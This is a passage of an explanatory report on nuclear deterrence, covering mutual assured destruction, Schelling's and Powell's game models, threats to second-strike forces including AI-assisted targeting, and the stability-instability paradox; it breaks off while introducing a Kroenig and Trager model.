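# Mutual assured destruction, the stability-instability paradox, and whether the spread of destructive weapons can produce peace

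## Basic ideas: deterrence, retaliation and the spread of weapons

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two states could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Strategists have long used the idea to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other directly, although they were bitter rivals and both took part in wars elsewhere, including Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. On this account, neither government dared to begin a war it could not survive. If the power to destroy made two hostile governments careful, it might make others careful too, and the spread of nuclear weapons to more states might then reduce the number of wars. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, but some theorists have drawn it, while others have reached the opposite conclusion from much the same premises.

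### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. For example, a government that cannot stop incoming missiles may warn that it will destroy the attacker's cities in reply. In deterrence by denial, the defender makes the attack unlikely to succeed. An island state might line its coast with anti-ship missiles so that an invader expects to lose its fleet before landing. Nuclear deterrence has mostly relied on punishment, because missiles are hard to shoot down and a single warhead that gets through can wreck a city.

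A threat of punishment does little to deter an attack unless the weapons needed to carry it out would survive that attack. A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's means of retaliation, such as a surprise salvo against all its bomber bases and missile silos. A second-strike force consists of weapons that would survive a first strike and could still retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example.

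In strategists' usage, a state has a "first-strike capability" if it can attack another state and leave it unable to retaliate in any significant way. A state with one working bomb can fire it first, but that alone does not give it a first-strike capability in this sense. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, used the phrase this way in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*. He said that the Soviet Union had a powerful nuclear arsenal but did not have a first-strike capability and could not get one in the foreseeable future.

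Counterforce means targeting the other side's weapons, such as its missile silos. Targeting its cities, such as a steel town, is called countervalue. Every first strike is a counterforce attack, but a state may also want counterforce weapons to destroy whatever the enemy has not yet fired once a war has begun.

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, either by choice or through loss of control. For example, a border skirmish escalates when one army calls in air strikes and the other responds by firing missiles at the airfields.

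Preventive and pre-emptive attacks differ in what the attacker fears. In a preventive attack, a state strikes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, well before Iraq could have built a weapon. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the other side is about to do so. The textbook example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to attack. The spread of nuclear weapons can provoke both kinds of attack, because a state still building its first bomb invites a preventive attack, and a state that keeps its few bombs in the open may tempt an enemy to pre-empt in a crisis.

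### "Balance of terror", "assured destruction" and MAD

Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, probably coined the phrase "balance of terror" in 1955, when he remarked that it had replaced the balance of power. Three years later, *Coexistence and Ideology* (1958) explained why the phrase had caught on. The old balance compared the resources that each coalition could mobilise against the other in a long war. Hydrogen bombs had made that comparison pointless, since a few could paralyse a medium-sized country and a few dozen could cause tens of millions of casualties in a country the size of Russia or the United States. By the end of 1958, so many people took comfort in the phrase that Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) to unsettle them. He insisted that to deter an attack, a state must be able to strike back after suffering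 one.

"Assured destruction" began as a way to decide how many missiles to buy. In August 1963 officials in the US Department of Defense used the term to justify a force of 1,200 Minuteman missiles by 1969, judging that a larger force would add little usable military power and that a smaller one would leave too much to chance. A critique of their reasoning, preserved in the Office of the Historian's *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, predicted that Alain Enthoven, one of the Pentagon's chief analysts, would probably keep the same figures and change only the rationale for them.

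McNamara then attached percentages to the term. McNamara (1964), in *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, a top-secret memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would be enough. He wrote that it seemed reasonable to assume that the ability to destroy 25 percent of the Soviet population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would suffice. The force had a narrower purpose than later popular accounts of MAD suggest. It was meant to deter a calculated, deliberate nuclear attack on the United States, which excludes accidents and most of the wars that states fight.

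The percentages varied. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later gave the standard as 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on those years. In his 1967 speech McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy more than a third of the population and half of the industry. Enthoven and Smith called the standard a "judgment" that the Secretary of Defense had reached and that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Nobody had derived it from evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. So although it is a decent guide to how American planners sized their forces, it doesn't reliably show how much damage it takes to deter a government. This becomes important when a government has only a handful of weapons to threaten with.

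Up to this point the phrase described something that one side could do to the other. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, added "mutual" to produce the acronym MAD. He meant it as an insult, since he thought it irrational for a country to base its safety on weapons that could destroy whole societies. Reference works usually date the term to 1962, but that would put it before the Pentagon documents above, so the date may be wrong. The name stuck, and people who thought the arrangement was rational came to use it too.

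### A condition two states are in, and a policy a state chooses

Much of the argument about MAD goes wrong because the word covers two things. As a condition, MAD is a fact about two arsenals, and it holds whether or not anyone likes it. The chart *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* offers a simple notation. Let D1 be the damage that a state could do to its rival's society by attacking first, and D2 the damage that it could still do after absorbing an all-out counterforce attack. D2 is smaller than D1, because some of the weapons will have gone. Now let U be the least damage that the rival's leaders would find unacceptable. Two states, A and B, are in the condition of MAD when both of these hold:

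- A's D2 against B is at least as large as B's U
- B's D2 against A is at least as large as A's U

McNamara's percentages were a guess at U for the Soviet Union. The inequalities also show why a warhead count is a poor measure of deterrence, since a thousand bombs on three airfields may yield a smaller D2 than a few dozen at sea.

By this test, MAD existed for only part of the Cold War. The chart shows an American monopoly from 1945 to 1952, a "delicate balance" from 1953 to 1961, when either side might have gained by striking first, and American superiority until 1967. Mutual deterrence between two secure second-strike forces begins only in 1968, with question marks over the mid-1980s. Other historians would move these dates by some years. But if they are even roughly right, the superpowers got through more than twenty years of hostility, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, before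 the condition that supposedly kept them at peace was fully in place.

As a policy, MAD means deliberately maintaining the condition. A government that follows it accepts that its own population is exposed. It forgoes missile defences, large civil-defence programmes and weapons accurate enough to threaten the rival's retaliatory force, because any of these would lower the rival's D2 and might make the rival nervous enough to strike first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, came close to making this policy law.

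The United States never followed the policy in a pure form. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* shows that even under McNamara, the aim was to be able to destroy the attacker as a viable society and, if deterrence failed, to limit the damage to the United States and its allies. Official policy later moved further away from it. According to Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, American governments began in the mid-1970s to openly call some counterforce weapons necessary for credible deterrence, and by the mid-1980s they had stopped declaring that the deterrent rested on a threat to Soviet population and industry.

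Keith Payne is a long-standing critic of MAD who thinks it a bad guide to present-day forces, and readers who favour arms control will dispute that conclusion. His history is still useful because it shows that MAD as a condition could persist even when the policy changed. Washington could renounce the threat to cities, buy more accurate missiles and fund research into defences without making American cities any less exposed to Soviet retaliation. Theorists who claim that MAD keeps the peace nearly always mean the condition, while critics who reply that no sensible government ever believed in MAD mean the policy, so they can both be right.

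### Larger arsenals and more owners

"Proliferation" also has two meanings. Arms-control specialists call the growth of existing arsenals vertical proliferation and the acquisition of weapons by new states horizontal proliferation. In this report, "spread" means horizontal proliferation.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the estimates below of their holdings in January 2026. The usable stockpile covers warheads that armed forces have deployed or could deploy after some preparation. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

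| State | First nuclear test | Usable stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | no confirmed date | 90 | 90 |
| All nine | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

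Several of these figures are uncertain. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads, though it has probably assembled fewer. Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

The number of nuclear warheads and the number of countries that have them can move in opposite directions. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It has since fallen by more than four-fifths, but over the same forty years Pakistan and North Korea each carried out a first nuclear test. Lately the number of usable warheads has grown without any new country acquiring them. *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026) reported that the number available for use rose in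 2025 for the ninth year running, and that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are scrapping retired warheads. China's arsenal is growing fastest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

The table counts warheads, so it cannot show which pairs of states are in a state of MAD. Russia and the United States plainly are. They own about 83 percent of the usable warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Kristensen and Korda list no deployed warheads for Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, whose weapons they believe are in storage. Whether a small stored arsenal would survive a determined first strike depends on how well its owner can hide it, disperse it and ready it in time. China may now keep a few dozen warheads on missiles, some of them possibly aboard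 submarines, and it is building an early-warning system, apparently to make its second-strike force more secure.

### Would more such weapons mean more peace?

If mutual vulnerability kept two rivals from war, would giving destructive weapons to more actors keep them from war too? SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned in the institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that influential voices, including some world leaders, now promote nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. He thinks relying on them more heavily could greatly increase nuclear risks. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks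 but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

A nuclear weapon might protect the state that owns it and still make its neighbourhood more dangerous, so whether it deters attack on its owner and whether it reduces war are separate questions. The second answer also depends on which wars one counts. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in the 1960s that two states that feel safe from nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller ones. The long peace between the superpowers may also have had causes other than mutual assured destruction. Finally, cyber weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI could give destructive power to companies or small groups, which have no cities for anyone to threaten in return.

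Theorists hold two main views on whether the spread of nuclear weapons can produce peace. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known optimist, argued that a gradual spread would make war rarer because new owners would face the same fear of retaliation that restrained the old ones. Pessimists, most prominently Scott Sagan, argue that each new owner makes nuclear war more likely, whether by accident, by miscalculation or because a rival attacks before the new arsenal is ready.

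## How the threat of mutual destruction can prevent nuclear war

In the simplest account of nuclear deterrence, two governments can each strike the other or wait. Both would rather live in peace than win a nuclear war, but a government that expects an attack may still think it safer to attack first. The outcome depends largely on whether each side's weapons would survive a first strike.

### A game of striking or waiting

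In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) assigned payoffs to this choice. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks. If only one side attacks, it disarms its rival and gets 0.5, while the victim gets −0.5. If both attack, each gets 0.

The table compares A's payoffs in his version of the game with those in a second version, in which both sides have second-strike forces. There, a first strike does not disarm the other side, so both sides get the victim's payoff of −0.5 if there is a war. B's payoffs mirror A's.

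| What A and B do | Vulnerable forces | Second-strike forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 | 1 |
| A strikes, B waits | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A waits, B strikes | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both strike | 0 | −0.5 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own choice. When forces are vulnerable, there are two equilibria, one in which both sides wait and one in which both strike. If A expects B to wait, A does better by waiting too (a payoff of 1 rather than 0.5), but if A expects B to strike, A does better by striking (0 rather than −0.5). Whether the two governments end up at peace or at war therefore depends on what they expect of each other.

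With second-strike forces, A gains nothing by striking, whatever B does. Striking lowers A's payoff from 1 to −0.5 if B waits, and leaves it at −0.5 if B strikes. "Both strike" is still an equilibrium, but only if each government is completely certain that the other will attack. Any chance that the other will wait makes waiting the better choice.

Schelling assumes that each government prefers peace to disarming its rival in a first strike. A more aggressive government might value a successful first strike more than peace, at 1.5, and it would then attack a vulnerable rival even if it felt completely safe. Second-strike forces restrain that government as well, because they make a successful first strike impossible.

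### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling illustrated the danger of vulnerable forces with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. American officials had a similar worry from the first years of the arms race. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), a collection of essays, quotes a 1950 report to the National Security Council which warned that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

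Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war like this. He gave each side a fixed probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through accident, misjudgement or irrationality, and assumed both sides knew it. In his model, the two sides' fears do not feed on each other and gradually raise the risk. If the probability is 20 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and striking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and striking 0.1, so both strike.

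War becomes certain once either side's chance of attacking exceeds 1 − *h*, where *h* is the payoff to a lone attacker. In this game the threshold is 50 percent, and below it fear adds nothing to the existing risk. Only one side needs to be unreliable. If B is 80 percent likely to attack, A will strike first in self-defence, and B, expecting this, will strike too. Vulnerable weapons are so dangerous because they raise the payoff to a surprise attack. If that payoff were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a 10 percent chance of attack would be enough to set off the war.

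Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, called this kind of tipping point the "critical risk". Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined it as:

critical risk = (no war − striking first) ÷ (no war − being struck first)

He assumed that a government that decides to strike always manages to strike first, so Schelling's payoffs give a critical risk of one third by this formula, not one half. With second-strike forces, striking first is as bad as being struck, so the critical risk rises to 1.

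Ellsberg used the idea to criticise a plan to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would therefore have more reason to expect an attack and more to lose by waiting, so adding these missiles could make them more likely to strike.

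A state can gain when its rival's weapons become safer from attack. Schelling compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's book, Schelling recalled that senators once asked McNamara why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building invulnerable forces. McNamara replied that Soviet leaders would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to attack themselves.

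### Why a second-strike force is hard to build and keep

The game assumes that second-strike forces exist, as did many commentators in 1958. One journalist wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving such a large attack at about one in a million.

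In his account, a retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. A missile submarine is hard to find, but its commanders may struggle to get an order through to it, and its small missiles have less room for decoys. Many people also believed, wrongly, that a third of American bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. The average bomber flew about 4 percent of the time, often without bombs.

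The Soviet Union built a large missile force later than Wohlstetter expected, so the early 1960s were less dangerous for the United States than he had feared. The American government still acted on his argument by keeping some armed bombers in the air, retiring missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and putting new missiles in scattered concrete silos and in submarines.

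Having more launchers reduces the chance that a first strike destroys them all, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it destroys all *n* launchers is then 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 0.59 for 5 launchers and 0.12 for 20.

It is optimistic to assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', because launchers may share a radio network, a software fault or a hiding method that the enemy has worked out. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker has found such a weakness and can destroy every launcher, and that otherwise it has an 80 percent chance of destroying each one independently. Any single launcher still faces a 90 percent chance of destruction, but adding launchers helps much less than it would if their survival were fully independent.

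| Launchers | Chance of losing all, independent failures | Chance of losing all, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.50 |

The last column stays at or above one half no matter how many identical launchers a state has. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon, since a breakthrough in finding submarines does not make silos easier to destroy.

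Analysts disagree about whether the force of five deters anyone. An attacker would face a 41 percent chance that at least one launcher survived. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that believes even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough. That seems right for a government choosing between attack and a tolerable peace. But Wohlstetter insisted that deterrence depends on comparing risks. A government that expects to be hit within hours may prefer a 41 percent chance of facing one or two warheads to the near-certainty of facing five.

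By Schelling's arithmetic, deep cuts on both sides can make a first strike easier and cheating on an arms treaty more rewarding. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state starts with 200, the enemy needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400.

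### Why would anyone carry out the threat?

B's threat to retaliate can be hard to believe even if its weapons are certain to survive an attack. If A has already destroyed B's cities, retaliation would bring nobody back and might provoke A into firing its remaining weapons. The threat is even harder to believe as a response to anything less than an all-out attack. The Soviet Union might well have doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York over a few miles of German road. The political scientist Robert Powell, who treats this as the central difficulty in the theory, asks in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) why two such arsenals don't cancel each other out.

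A government that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still do things that make one more likely. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver speeds up until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker wouldn't believe a threat to crash the car deliberately, but he can see that at this speed they might crash anyway. Putting forces on alert or fighting a limited war creates a similar risk, because either could lead to a nuclear war that nobody ordered. If a state creates a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe and its opponent doesn't back down, the state still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding catastrophe. Schelling added that avoiding it doesn't prove the tactic is safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game is safe.

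Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), object that this answer leaves out the people who make the decision. Unless someone has built an automatic doomsday machine, a leader still has to choose how to respond to an accident in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, but President Kennedy could still choose how to respond. They argue that much of the chance in a crisis comes from human emotion, because nobody can be sure that a frightened, humiliated or vengeful leader will act rationally. Emotion also makes the threat to retaliate after a nuclear strike more credible, since an attacker can't count on the survivors to reason coolly about whether revenge is worthwhile.

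The other objection is that the method is too dangerous to use. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, describes a memorandum he wrote for Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, its main aim should be to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a wider war, not to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this a "mug's game" because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans then twelve, until one side decided it was better to strike first with everything.

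In the strike-or-wait game, both sides are safest when the chance of an unintended attack is lowest, but Schelling's threats work only if that chance is high enough to frighten someone. Mutual vulnerability therefore protects much better against a deliberate all-out attack than against the many lesser actions that governments have tried to deter with it.

### What missile defence does to a crisis

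Powell turned Schelling's idea into a model. He defines a state's resolve, *R*, as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to win a crisis. Let *w* be the value of winning, *s* the cost of giving in and *d* the cost of suffering a nuclear strike. Running a risk *r* is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and giving in is worth −*s*. The state will therefore accept any risk up to:

*R* = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + *d*)

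If *w* and *s* are both 10 and *d* is 190, for instance, *R* is 10 percent.

A crisis then works like an auction in which the two sides bid with risk. The side willing to go higher wins, but both run the risk reached by the time the loser gives up. If both know which side is more resolute, the other gives way at once and there is no crisis. The danger comes when each thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, states usually stop well short of their limit. In one of Powell's examples, a state willing to accept a risk of up to 10 percent ends up running a risk of about 1.5 percent.

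A missile defence that stops a fraction *e* of incoming warheads reduces the expected harm from an attack from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*. In the example above, a defence that stops half the warheads raises the state's resolve from 10 to 19 percent, and one that stops nine-tenths raises it to 69 percent.

Powell applied this to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. Without a missile defence, it may be clear that the small state cares more about the outcome, and Washington stays out. With a moderately good defence, Washington is more willing to intervene, neither side knows who will yield, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises. In the model, that chance falls below its original level only when the defence is almost flawless. The chance that a warhead lands on an American city also rises before it falls. American leaders push harder because they have less to lose,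 even if nobody overrates the defence, and they come out ahead on average because they win more often. Powell chose his numbers for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Missile defence raises a different worry when two countries both have large arsenals, because a system far too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few warheads a country has left after a first strike against it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty guarded against this, but the United States left it in 2002. President Trump's Golden Dome programme, announced in 2025, is meant to put interceptors in space.

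### What now threatens second-strike forces

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building many of them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that all three methods are becoming less effective. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If misses are independent, two warheads per silo would have destroyed about 17 percent of silos in 1985 and 99 percent in 2017. Better satellites, drones and ground sensors make mobile launchers harder to hide, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press still think states can build forces that would survive an attack, but they expect rich countries to manage it and weaker ones to struggle, which matters for any argument that new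 nuclear states would be safe.

The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of American silos. The foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the missile force, maintains that each silo can withstand anything short of several high-yield warheads. An enemy would therefore have to launch an enormous attack on American soil and could not quietly destroy the bombers and submarines. Even if silos are no longer sure to survive, they still force an attacker to begin on a scale that invites retaliation from everything it misses.

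Attackers may not need nuclear weapons to do this kind of damage. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its agents had smuggled in by truck. Russia could still retaliate because its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, but a country with only bombers could not have been sure of that. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, considers the raid alongside Israel's campaign against Iran, which badly reduced Iran's ability to fire missiles back. It concludes that China, which has put much of its effort into silos, is more exposed to a disarming strike than its warhead count suggests.

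AI could speed up the search for hidden weapons. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought machine learning might help find mobile launchers and submarines in large volumes of sensor data. But they added that an attacker must track every target until its weapons arrive, which is much harder than finding each one once. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could nonetheless make a disarming strike possible. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker who achieved surprise would not have to hunt for them. Russia and China could disperse the launchers in a crisis, but the other side might see this as preparation to attack.

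Pimpale accepts that some weapons would survive a first strike, so his scenario depends on missile defence. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of Russia's 4,400 usable warheads would leave 220. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, and the misses were independent, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one but would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors so cheap that a superpower could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space. Nobody has yet shown that costs will fall that far, and Russia would have time to respond while its rival built them.

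Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and national security, similarly argued in a March 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would leave the basic stakes unchanged. They conceded, though, that very fast progress in AI might open periods of vulnerability before rivals could adapt. AI can also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve decoys and deception and to work as a "fog of war machine".

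These replies make a successful disarming strike on Russia or the United States look very unlikely for now. They are weaker for small arsenals, and weaker against a breakthrough that exposes every submarine or launcher of one type at once, because extra numbers don't protect against a weakness they all share. Fear of such a breakthrough may also do damage before one arrives. Horowitz and colleagues warn that governments worried about their second-strike forces will be more tempted by risky automation. A human decision-maker is only a partial safeguard, because AI and other new technologies can also corrupt the information that person relies on (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025).

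### Six conditions for the mechanism

Mutual destruction can deter an attack only if all of the following hold, at least roughly.

1. **Retaliation survives.** Enough weapons must outlast a first strike, along with someone to give the order and a way to send it.
2. **The victim can identify the attacker.** A missile fired from land leaves a track that leads back to its owner. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment.
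3. **The attacker has something to lose that retaliation can hit.** Governments have cities, armies and their own hold on power. A small group may have none of these.
4. **Each side can see the other's capability.** A secret arsenal deters nobody, but a government that reveals too much helps the enemy to aim. States with missile submarines deal with this by showing that they have them and hiding where they are.
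5. **Weapons are used only on orders.** Deterrence offers a rival safety in return for restraint. If a false alarm or a rogue officer could start the war anyway, restraint buys less, and above the critical risk it buys nothing.
6. **No defence cancels the damage.** After interceptors and shelters have done their work, the attacker must still expect more harm than its leaders would accept.

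## How nuclear stability can make smaller wars more likely

Where all six conditions hold, neither side can expect to gain from starting a nuclear war. The stability-instability paradox is the claim that this safety makes conventional war, meaning war without nuclear weapons, more likely. If two governments are confident that a border war or a seizure of territory won't lead to a nuclear exchange, their nuclear weapons do less to discourage them from attempting either. In the paradox's name, "stability" refers to nuclear war and "instability" to conventional war.

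### Liddell Hart, Snyder and Jervis

In the 1950s, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart thought that to the extent the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it made "limited war pursued by widespread local aggression" more likely. Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, dates the remark to 1954, while Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, date it to 1956. The dates may differ because Liddell Hart's 1960 book, according to The Spectator's *Former Weapons* (1960), reprinted essays from both years.

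President Eisenhower's government had threatened "massive retaliation" to deter local aggression as well as all-out attack, but the threat became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could retaliate just as massively. Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that Soviet leaders still had "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity". In his 1965 essay *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, he argued more generally that nuclear weapons had added a second balance to the old balance of conventional forces, and that the more stable the nuclear balance became, the less stable the conventional one tended to be.

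The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its most quoted wording in 1984. He argued that the more firmly the military balance rules out an all-out nuclear war, the "less stable" it becomes "at lower levels of violence". Jervis discussed the paradox again in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), but he belonged to a school that doubted how much freedom it gave states to fight smaller wars. In this school's view, leaders have good reason to avoid even small fights over anything their rival considers vital, because they cannot be sure a conventional war will stay conventional.

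The paradox worried people most in Western Europe. In 1955 NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, facing about 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western Soviet Union. Later scholars thought such counts exaggerated the Soviet advantage. If Soviet leaders believed that no American president would risk American cities for German ones, they might expect to win a conventional war and keep what they took. Kapur (2005) notes in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that Nikita Khrushchev used this argument to threaten the Western position in Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

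The United States responded by making nuclear escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, placed short-range nuclear weapons where an invader would overrun them unless the defenders fired them first, and planned limited nuclear strikes that a president might plausibly order. Officials called this "coupling" a European war to a nuclear one. Kroenig and Trager observe that officials avoided the word "destabilise", although it described the policy accurately.

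Kapur argues that the Soviet Union's failure to attack does not refute the paradox, because NATO's measures may have worked. That is fair, but it also means that Cold War Europe cannot confirm the paradox, since an invasion would have counted as evidence for it and the lack of one is credited to NATO.

### Three claims that share the name

In the standard version of the paradox, which Snyder and Jervis had in mind, two states are freer to fight limited wars when both have secure second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. Nuclear pairs with such forces should therefore fight limited wars more often than nuclear pairs without them.

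In a looser version, merely having nuclear weapons frees a state to fight. Robert Rauchhaus and other statisticians have mostly studied this version, comparing states with and without the bomb. Evidence for it doesn't necessarily support the standard version, because a state can have nuclear weapons without having a stable rivalry, as when it keeps three bombs at a single airfield.

Kapur makes a third claim, that a real danger of nuclear escalation can encourage provocation, which is nearly the reverse of the standard version. His example is Pakistan, which wants to change the border in Kashmir but would probably lose a long conventional war against India. If nuclear escalation were almost impossible, India could answer a small Pakistani attack with a full-scale invasion. Pakistan can risk the small attack only because Indian leaders fear that an invasion could lead to nuclear war. The danger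 also brings in foreign mediators, who may get Pakistan better terms than it could get alone.

What a stable nuclear balance does therefore depends on whether the state that wants change has the stronger or the weaker army.

| State that wants change | Nuclear escalation very unlikely | Escalation likely only if the war grows |
|---|---|---|
| Has the stronger army (NATO's view of the Soviet Union) | Can attack and expect to win | Must fear that winning will trigger a nuclear reply |
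| Has the weaker army (Kapur's view of Pakistan) | Must fear a full conventional reply | Can attack on a small scale and rely on the risk to restrain its rival |

Kapur's argument holds only if a small attack is unlikely to cause nuclear war straight away. If any skirmish might do so, the weaker state would hold back too. The risk of nuclear war therefore encourages provocation only when it is high enough to deter an invasion but low enough for the weaker state to attempt a raid.

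Scholars have often treated these claims as one. Kapur found that Kenneth Waltz attributed violence in South Asia to the impossibility of fighting at high levels, while Sumit Ganguly, a specialist on the region, attributed it to the fear of nuclear escalation. Both called their explanation the stability-instability paradox. The difference matters for policy because safer arsenals in South Asia would lead to more small attacks if the standard version is right, but fewer if Kapur is right.

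### A model of the standard version

Kroenig and Trager, in a working draft, modeled the standard version as a game. Two states dispute something worth 1. State 1 holds a share *q* at first, and State 2 holds the rest. Either can start a conventional war, which State 1 wins with probability *p*. The winner takes everything, but the states suffer losses of *c*₁ and *c*₂ from the fighting, which both know before they decide.

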